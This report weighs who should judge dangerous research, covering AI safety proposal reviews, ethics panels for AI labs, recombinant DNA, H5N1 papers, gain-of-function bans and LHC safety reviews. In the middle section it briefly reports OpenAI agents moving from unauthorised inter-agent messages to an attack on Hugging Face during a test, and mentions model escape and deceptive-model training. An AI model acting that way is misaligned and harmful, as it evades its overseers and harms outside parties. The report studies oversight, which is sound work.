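Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often the two pairs preferred the same proposal. The pairs would agree about 50% of the time by chance.

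| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels together | 53% | 49% |

Only researchers who still felt sure of their judgement after the discussion agreed with the other pair of researchers clearly more often than chance, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the comparisons. To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The team estimated that experienced researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. A more conventional method gave 83%, but covered only 50 of the pairs.

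The 77% therefore describes fairly clear cases, but an ethics committee also has to decide the hard ones. The 53% for all first judgements is probably closer to what a committee could expect from its members before they discuss a case.

Even with such low agreement, individual reviewers may still be useful. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability *q*. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If that equals 53%, *q* is about 62%. A majority of seven such reviewers, the minimum size of a Chinese committee, would be right about 75% of the time. But 53% is so close to the 50% expected by chance that *q* could be lower, and the members' errors may not be independent.

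Some of the disagreement would be easy to reduce. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about things like how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

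TASTE measures the quality of safety research, not its danger. An excellent proposal might involve training a deceptive model or testing a hacking model with its safeguards off. Experts might agree more about danger than about quality, or less. But their different expectations about future AI would probably divide them on danger too, since a reviewer who doubts that a model can escape will see little need for a stronger test environment.

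AI models could in principle help with the shortage of reviewers, but they did worse than people on this test. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others scored close to chance. Some models' estimates changed by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that answered different questions, so later models may well catch up with people.

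### Whether such a review could bind a company

Stanford's review works because university researchers need HAI's grants, which average roughly $420,000 per proposal. An ethics panel has no such grant to withhold from a commercial laboratory that pays for its own research.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make teams pass the review before they get something else they need, such as permission to hire. At an AI laboratory, withholding computing power would probably work better. No team would get the processors for a large training run or a hacking test until a panel had approved the plan. This could restrain a careless team, but management could still abolish the panel or overrule it, as OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

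An outsider could bind management as well only by controlling something the company needs. A cloud provider, for example, could refuse to supply computing power for projects that no independent panel had reviewed. But providers earn money from the work they would be delaying, and some also own part of the laboratory, as Amazon does with Anthropic.

A law avoids this problem because it applies no matter who pays for the research. China has shown that a government can impose such a duty on private companies, but not how well it works. A country that copied the Chinese rules would have to decide how many projects to send to outside experts. If it sent only a few, as China does, the company's own committee alone would judge the rest. Sending every large training run and every test with safeguards off would require many more qualified reviewers than are available now.

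Reviewers who see only the plan can also miss dangers that appear later. OpenAI's agents went from unauthorised messages to the attack on Hugging Face in two months, so a yearly check, or even the six-monthly one that China requires for projects on its list, could easily have come too late. China also requires project leaders to report new risks promptly, but they can do so only if someone recognises the risks, which OpenAI's on-call staff failed to do.

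An ethics panel could have made the decision easier for the staff on duty by requiring OpenAI to agree in advance on what would end the test. If the approved plan had required them to stop the run after any unauthorised communication between agents, they would not have had to judge how serious it was.

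## Recombinant DNA and dangerous viruses: biologists, citizens and the state

For more than fifty years, American biologists have argued about who should judge dangerous experiments. The scientists doing the work, a panel of city residents, a federal advisory board and the White House have all been the judge at different times. The scientists were first. In 1974 they asked their own field to stop some experiments, although no accident had happened.

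### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the viral DNA would multiply in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack thought it would be a disaster if a virus that laboratories were handling so casually turned out to cause cancer in people. He had no authority over Berg, but Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment.

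New enzymes soon made it much easier to cut and join DNA, so more laboratories could do it. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

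About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, proposed that the precautions for each experiment should match its estimated risk. These included physical precautions, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants still opposed the most dangerous experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

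Asilomar dealt almost entirely with laboratory safety. The participants chose not to discuss biological warfare, gene therapy, patents on organisms, or who would bear the risks and who would profit. The most vocal scientific critics of the research, a group within Science for the People, stayed away and sent an open letter accusing molecular biologists of taking over a decision in which the public should have a direct part.

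Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who helped to organise Asilomar, defended its narrow agenda in a talk she submitted to Congress, which the House Committee on Science and Technology printed in *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She agreed that people should debate the ethics of genetic engineering, but in a broader setting and with more participants than a meeting on laboratory practice. She also argued that scientists must acquire knowledge before they can take responsibility for its use. That argument is weakest for weapons, because scientists cannot control who uses a method once they have published it. Biologists faced this problem in 2011 with two papers on bird flu.

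### The NIH guidelines

The director of NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976, after NIH advisory committees had discussed them in public meetings (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*). The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. P3 required restricted entry and low air pressure, so that air flowed into the laboratory and not out. P4 also required airlocks, showers, changes of clothing and treatment of all waste. The guidelines also graded the bacteria researchers used. The EK-2 level required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that fewer than one cell in 100 million would pass on the recombinant DNA outside the laboratory.

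NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee interpreted the rules and certified the weakened strains. Each university had its own biohazards committee, which checked individual experiments and laboratories. Singer thought the threat of losing grants was a powerful sanction. She reported that some researchers had made material in keeping with the Asilomar recommendations, then willingly destroyed it when the stricter NIH guidelines prohibited it.

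Singer also admitted that NIH could not enforce the guidelines against companies or anyone else working without federal money, and she doubted that NIH, as the main sponsor of the research, was the right body to police it. She acknowledged that the guidelines rested on judgement and consensus because, apart from some work with toxins and antibiotic resistance, nobody knew whether recombinant DNA could produce a hazardous organism.

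The guidelines slowed the work, which gave researchers time to find out whether it was dangerous. As the experiments continued without producing the feared organisms, NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s. The scientists who recommended the precautions of 1974 had no firm basis for estimating the danger, although those precautions may look excessive now.

### How Cambridge came to judge Harvard and MIT

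Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its scientists thought the work unsafe, and their dispute reached the press in June 1976. The Harvard Crimson's *The Inevitability of Discovery* pointed out that until then only the university's scientists and administrators had taken part in the decision.

The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot. He called a public hearing, which happened to fall on the day NIH issued its guidelines. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were not scientists.

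After a second hearing on 7 July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on only those experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) objected that the less strictly contained work, which Harvard and MIT were already doing, might be just as dangerous, since nobody had measured the risks on which NIH based its containment levels. The group also complained that Harvard's representatives had chosen the speakers on both sides.

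The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two other ways of choosing its members. A mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have spent its time fighting over the neutral members. A panel of biologists would have repeated the original dispute, because it would be "extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists who did not have preconceived views". He also raised the problem of letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

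Sullivan therefore appointed nine residents, none of whom did this kind of research. The list in Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, includes:

- Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as vice-chairman
- John Brusch, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
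- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped to run an environmental and social policy programme at Tufts University
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to the board of a hospital

The board's members were lay people in that none was a molecular biologist, but several knew a good deal about disease, engineering or public policy. Daniel Branton, who headed Harvard's biohazards committee, thought a citizens' committee was a proper way to decide. Vellucci would not vote for the research without a 100% guarantee of safety, which no board could have given him.

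### What the residents decided

The board had to advise whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, ask the universities' biohazards committees for reports and call for laboratory plans. Sullivan also asked that the health commissioner be free to attend those committees' meetings and receive their minutes, which would have given the city a regular observer inside the operators' safety bodies.

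Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took five. By the end it had eight members, with Hayes as chairman. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, on both sides, then deliberated for 25 hours. The council extended the moratorium by three months, and then by another 30 days when the board reported in January 1977, though Vellucci had wanted another 90. The delay had little effect on Harvard, since its P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June, but MIT already had some that it could have used.

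The board concluded unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. According to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*, the most important was that every P3 experiment had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK-2 level, an idea the board took from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this requirement was excessive for P3 research and suitable for P4 experiments. Hayes answered that NIH might later allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories, and that weaker bacteria would add safety "at not much trouble to the researcher".

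Meselson nevertheless admired the board's work, and so did George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had opposed the research, even though the board decided against him. Singer told Congress that the board's report should settle any doubt that the public could deal with complex technical questions. When scientists who disagree about the answer both respect how a board reached it, the procedure was probably fair, but their respect is weaker evidence that the answer was correct.

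In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's amendment to ban the research completely and unanimously adopted the board's proposals. Vellucci voted for them too, but filed an affidavit stating that he still opposed the work. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* calls the resulting ordinance the first law in the United States on recombinant DNA research. The ordinance barred the most dangerous experiments, those needing P4 containment, from the city. It also created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee all recombinant DNA work there, whoever paid for it, which closed the gap Singer had described in the NIH guidelines.

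The rules also went beyond NIH's by requiring universities to put laboratory technicians on their biohazards committees and train staff in safety, according to the National Library of Medicine's archive. Technicians would probably be among the first to suffer from an accident, and they see whether scientists follow the rules. NIH moved in a similar direction in 1978, when it began to require local safety committees to include members from outside the institution.

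The council could regulate research only within Cambridge. Councillor Barbara Ackerman, who had guided the proposals through, said that scientists who could not work in Cambridge laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). She was joking, but her remark describes the unilateralist's curse between towns, in which research that one town forbids can still go ahead if another allows it.

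Like Asilomar, the board's inquiry overlooked deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Crimson that nearly all the concern had been about accidental release and that people had ignored deliberate misuse.

### The 2011 bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, had sponsored both.

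When the teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the US government sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that cannot forbid anything. Late in 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish only brief accounts of the findings, and that only vetted experts see the full data and methods. Healio's *NSABB defends decision to not publicize details of engineered virulent H5N1 strain* (2012) reports that the board's members defended this advice in both journals in February 2012. By then flu researchers had announced a voluntary pause in such work, much as Berg's committee had in 1974.

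In February, a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization reached the opposite conclusion and favoured full publication. Both Fouchier and Kawaoka took part in that meeting. According to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*, Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, attributed the difference to new data that the group had been the first to see, and asked the NSABB to reconsider.

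The new information made the work look less dangerous. Fouchier explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it, whereas many people had thought it was both contagious and deadly. Supporters of publication also argued that health officials who knew the mutations could watch for them in birds. On 29 and 30 March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's in full. The vote on Fouchier's was 12–6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision.

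Differences between the two papers help to explain the votes. Kawaoka built a hybrid of H5N1 and the much milder flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic, and it killed none of his ferrets. Fouchier started with a complete H5N1 virus, so a reader who repeated his work might make a virus closer to the one that was killing people.

### Whether officials tilted the vote

Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH in a six-page letter. An NIH office had set the agenda and chosen the speakers, and he believed these choices were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. He called the meeting one-sided and thought officials cared more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about weighing risks and benefits.

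Amy Patterson of NIH replied that nobody had designed the agenda to produce a particular result. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, she said that Osterholm had misunderstood the purpose of the meeting, and that the board was there to judge the revised papers in light of new data, not to reconsider its advice on the originals.

Patterson may be right about the purpose, but her answer does not address another of Osterholm's complaints. According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had in effect ruled out the board's original solution, which was to publish brief accounts and give vetted experts the full details, so members had to choose between full publication and no publication.

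Removing an option can change the result even if every member votes honestly. Suppose that seven of the twelve who voted to publish Fouchier's paper preferred limited publication, with full publication as their second choice, and that the six opponents also preferred limited to full publication. Limited publication would then have beaten full publication 13–5. Without that option, the seven would have voted with the other five, and full publication would have won 12–6. Nobody has published the members' full preferences, so this may not have happened, but the vote does not establish that most of them thought full publication was best.

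Officials may have had good reasons for removing the option. Osterholm's letter mentions international agreements, and it would have been hard to decide which experts around the world deserved access. However, NIH had funded both experiments, and an NIH office arranged the meeting to judge them. OpenAI had similar control over METR's inquiry. Even when the members of an expert board are independent, someone with an interest in the outcome can set its agenda.

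The NSABB also became involved very late, after the viruses had been made. It could limit what readers learned but could not undo the risk the experiments had created in the laboratory. As the board met, the government introduced a policy requiring agencies to look for dangerous work among the projects they funded, including those still under way.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals through the air. The White House also asked researchers who already had funding to stop these experiments voluntarily.

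The pause affected 21 NIH projects. Agencies could make exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security, and NIH let 10 of the 21 resume. The White House thus paused a broad category of work, and officials corrected it case by case. The White House also asked the NSABB to study the risks and benefits during the pause, so experts helped decide what came next.

The government published guidance for a new review system in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that December, when its parent, the health department, adopted the system. An agency that wanted to fund work likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus had to refer it to a panel in the department. The panel considered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The department did not name the reviewers. They saw only a handful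 of projects, because they depended on the funding agency to recognise which proposals needed review.

### The 2025 order and the NIH suspensions

A stricter policy from 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it and, in the meantime, to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". His executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also called for a public source of information about the research concerned, including, where the law allowed, projects that officials had stopped.

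NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. It then ordered institutions to search their existing projects and report by 30 June. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, NIH would terminate projects involving foreign organisations in countries without adequate oversight, suspend the rest, and accept no requests for exceptions.

NIH officials disagreed about which projects to stop. The director's office had asked NIAID to identify every project that might fall under the definition. NIAID staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be really dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered them to submit the full list for suspension. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reprints a statement in which NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate.

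Memoli could cite the text of the order if it required NIH to pause every project that might qualify and decide later which ones did. But the staff he overruled understood the projects better than anyone else at NIH, and they had already made those decisions. NIH did not publish the staff's reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the work they exempted was harmless or risky.

NIH eventually suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, as the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September 2026, and some studied antibodies with no direct link to a dangerous microbe. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The tuberculosis projects probably fell under the order because the definition includes making a microbe resistant to useful drugs. Researchers often breed resistant strains to learn how a drug works and how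 resistance develops.

A university had little recourse. It could sue, but in August 2025, in a dispute over other NIH grants, the Supreme Court indicated that claims over terminated grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. That court might eventually compensate a university but would be unlikely to get an experiment restarted.

### The ban of July 2026

The order had allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the administration took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and became public on 28 July. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director described the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

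The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful, more contagious, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts, and reviving an extinct one. The ban applies to all microbes, whereas the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. It also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but a White House group will monitor work that combines biology with AI.

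Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes is a separate category. The government may fund it after a review, which works as follows:

1. The lead scientist decides which category the proposal belongs to and attests to this in writing.
2. If the proposal may be dangerous, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent any of the banned outcomes.
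3. A single government-wide body, the Independent Third-Party Review Body, examines the plan and advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
4. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the institution's committee checks on it at least once a year.

The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless, a check similar to the repeat measurements in the Gujarat trial. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Despite its name, the body is partly a regulator, because federal agencies set it up and its members include officials. It must publish its members' names, an improvement on the 2017 panel, and report every year on its recommendations. The policy sets out no way for scientists to appeal against those recommendations.

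### The scientists' objections

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter control of this research, told reporters that the policy was so uncertain that it could turn out too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a fear that the country will be less prepared for future outbreaks. Like the security experts who signed the letter against the Fable order, these scientists could object only after officials had decided.

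Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he shares the policy's aim. A scientist must distinguish a "substantial risk" of a banned outcome, which rules out funding, from the mere possibility of one, which requires a review. A scientist whose laboratory receives $500,000 a year in federal life-science grants could lose $2.5 million over five years for misjudging this. Many will presumably avoid any experiment that might be judged a substantial risk, including some that the review body would have approved. The body could reduce this problem by publishing examples of its decisions.

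Other scientists welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson praised the separate review for uncertain cases, because no list can anticipate every experiment. He also pointed out that the ban covers work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In 2012 an expert board advised journals to publish their results, but the government will no longer pay anyone to repeat the experiments. Timing partly explains the difference. Refusing to publish in 2012 would have wasted work already done, while a ban stops the work before it can produce either danger or benefit.

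The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, but agencies have until 16 January 2027 to issue all their rules. They had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body. The suspensions of 2025 remain in force until the review body and the rules are both in place. In November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted that the government still needed new legislation to stop everyone in the United States from doing such research. A company that takes no federal money can therefore continue, as it could under the NIH guidelines of 1976.

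NIH is replacing those guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes rules for all hazardous biological material, whether or not it contains recombinant DNA, and a stronger role for local biosafety committees. NIH took comments until 19 October. Under the draft, an institution would publish its committee's membership on its website and give NIH a written assurance, valid for four years, that it follows the rules.

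### Residents, experts and officials compared

| Judge | Question | Time taken | Recourse for those who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge board, 1976–77 | May P3 research go ahead in the city, and how? | Five months | The city council had the final vote |
| NSABB, 2011–12 | Should journals publish the details? | About four months between its opposite recommendations | The government and journals could reject its advice |
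| White House, 2014 | Which work on three kinds of virus should stop? | Three years | Exceptions, which freed 10 of 21 projects |
| White House and NIH, from 2025 | Which projects might be dangerous gain-of-function research? | More than a year, with projects still suspended | No exceptions |

The Cambridge board could draw on earlier work to estimate the risk, since NIH had already sorted experiments by danger. The board took its main extra precaution from Michigan. The residents decided that the remaining risk was acceptable to the people who would bear it, a decision neither Harvard nor NIH could make for them. A similar board judging an AI laboratory would have more trouble, because no comparable scale of containment exists for AI agents and much of the evidence is secret.

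The residents also had more control over their inquiry than the NSABB had over its own. Sullivan set their question, but they could ask for more evidence, overrun their deadline and approve the research on conditions nobody had put to them in advance. The NSABB had two days and was in effect limited to two options. This probably helps explain why Wald praised the residents' board even though it had decided against him, while Osterholm attacked the NSABB's process after losing the vote.

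The residents get too much credit in hindsight, though, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people feared. The board would have looked wise after any decision short of a ban. If a dangerous organism had escaped from Harvard in 1978, people might now cite the same hundred hours of hearings and deliberation as a reason to leave such questions to experts.

Officials can act faster and over a wider area than a city board. In 2014 the White House stopped funding for a whole class of experiments nationwide at once, and it could not have waited for a hundred hours of hearings in every university town. A broad order will stop some harmless projects, so it matters how quickly somebody releases them. NIH released nearly half the projects in the 2014 pause. In 2025 its staff tried to release harmless projects at the outset, but Memoli stopped them, and in September 2026 the tuberculosis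 researchers were still waiting.

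## The Large Hadron Collider: a laboratory judges a risk to everyone

The residents of Cambridge had a claim to judge Harvard's research because an accident would have threatened them first. Experiments at two particle colliders raised the same question for everyone alive, because some people feared the experiments could destroy the Earth. The laboratories that ran the colliders chose the experts who judged the risk.

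### Black holes and strange matter

A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides nuclei of gold. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring that mainly collides protons.

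One fear was that a collision might make a microscopic black hole, an object so dense that nothing can escape its gravity. If it lasted, it might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow the planet.

The other main fear concerned strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, the strange quark, and some theorists thought it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it, a strangelet, might then convert every nucleus it touched. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for such a disaster:

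- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Very small strangelets survive long enough to do harm.
- A collision can produce one.
- The strangelet has a negative charge, so that it attracts nuclei, which are positive.

They considered each of these unlikely.

### Who reviewed the danger

The law professor Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the public argument to a July 1999 letter in *Scientific American* about black holes at RHIC. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the idea in a reply but called strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". Newspapers took an interest, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. CERN later commissioned two reviews of the LHC.

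| Review | Appointed by | Members | Who checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, 1999 | The laboratory's director | Busza and Jaffe (MIT), Sandweiss (Yale), Wilczek (Institute for Advanced Study) | *Reviews of Modern Physics* published a revised version in 2000 |
| CERN, 2003 | CERN's director-general | Blaizot, Iliopoulos, Madsen, Ross, Sonderegger and Specht, one of them a CERN physicist | CERN's 2008 group |
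| CERN, 2008 | CERN's management | Ellis, Giudice, Mangano, Tkachev and Wiedemann | CERN's Scientific Policy Committee |

CERN needed a second review because the theory kept changing. The Brookhaven panel had calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10^22 times weaker than the nuclear force, far too weak to make a black hole. But in 2001 the physicist Steven Giddings suggested that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. CERN's 2003 panel accepted that black holes might appear but argued that they would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974.

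Nobody had observed Hawking radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped persuade physicists that it exists, wrote with a colleague that whether real black holes emit it was still an open question. Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had missed his point, since physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. CERN nevertheless looked for an argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate.

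Four of the five members of the 2008 group worked at CERN, and the first version of their report listed CERN as the affiliation of the fifth, Igor Tkachev, too. One of the four, Michelangelo Mangano, wrote the long paper behind the new argument about black holes with Giddings. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises its governing council, approved both documents before the public saw them. METR is at least a separate organisation from Anthropic, whereas CERN staff wrote most of this review and a CERN committee checked it. Physicists elsewhere, including the executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division, endorsed the result afterwards.

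Johnson noticed that the documents described the danger as smaller as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The 2008 group wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and the committee wrote that black holes could not create a danger of any kind. Johnson also describes each earlier safety argument as abandoned. This is unfair to the 2008 group, which still expected black holes to evaporate and added further arguments in case they did not. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also criticises the shifting rationale, but concedes that the changes do not show the LHC to be dangerous.

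### The cosmic-ray argument

The main case for safety is that nature has already done the experiment. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. One that hits a proton at rest with an energy of 10^17 electronvolts produces a collision as powerful as the LHC's, in which two protons of 7 × 10^12 electronvolts meet head-on.
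2. About 5 × 10^−14 cosmic rays of at least this energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the whole surface, that makes about 250,000 a second.
3. In 4.5 billion years, more than 3 × 10^22 of them have struck the Earth.
4. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors would see about 10^17 collisions over its planned life. Nature has therefore run the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.
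5. The Earth and the Sun are still here, so such collisions do not destroy them.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with cosmic rays. Anything a cosmic ray makes keeps moving at great speed, while something made in the LHC may be slow enough to remain in the Earth. Similarly, when a moving car hits a parked one, the wreckage slides on down the road, but when two equally fast cars collide head-on, it stays where it is.

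Speed hardly matters for a black hole with an electric charge, because electrical forces would stop even a fast one inside the Earth. A fast neutral black hole could pass straight through, so the Earth's survival cannot rule out black holes that are both stable and neutral, although these would have to violate several accepted principles of physics.

Giddings and Mangano first calculated how fast a black hole could grow. If the universe has seven or more dimensions, counting time, it would need billions of years to threaten the Earth. With five, it could take as little as 300,000 years. For the faster cases, they looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would have vanished long ago. Neutron stars have magnetic fields that may slow incoming cosmic rays below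 LHC energies, so the argument relied mainly on eight white dwarfs of suitable mass, magnetic field and age.

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, replied in August 2008 that smaller black holes might pass through white dwarfs too, and that under a different theory the black holes could release energy dangerously fast. Giddings and Mangano answered the second objection within 19 days, but had not answered the first when Johnson wrote.

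Strangelets required separate evidence. The Moon has no atmosphere, so heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have hit heavy nuclei on its surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But a strangelet made this way would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz) therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in space, some of which would produce slow strangelets. Forming stars would sweep these up and then explode, so the number of exploding stars astronomers see limits how often this can happen. RHIC later supplied better evidence. Its collisions reached temperatures of over a trillion degrees, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of one producing a strangelet to that of making an ice cube in a furnace.

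### How small a risk is small enough

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge University, complained in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that nobody had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. Dar and his colleagues had put the chance of a disaster during ten years of running RHIC below 2 in 100 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied this bound by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

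The Brookhaven panel had been even more relaxed. In the first version of its report, it wrote that bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel recalculated its weakest bound as about 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths, and removed the reassuring words. It also stated that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, and nobody else openly took responsibility for that decision. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to have it reauthorised.

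For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which allowed at most about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a handful of people. A regulator applying the same standard to the death of everyone would have to require the chance to be well below 10^−15 per year. Counting future generations would lower the limit to about 10^−22.

Kent also found a partial answer to Rudner's question about how certain the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would have cancelled the first atomic test if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, a limit he had apparently chosen for the whole world without asking anyone. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the number up and that the real danger was far smaller.

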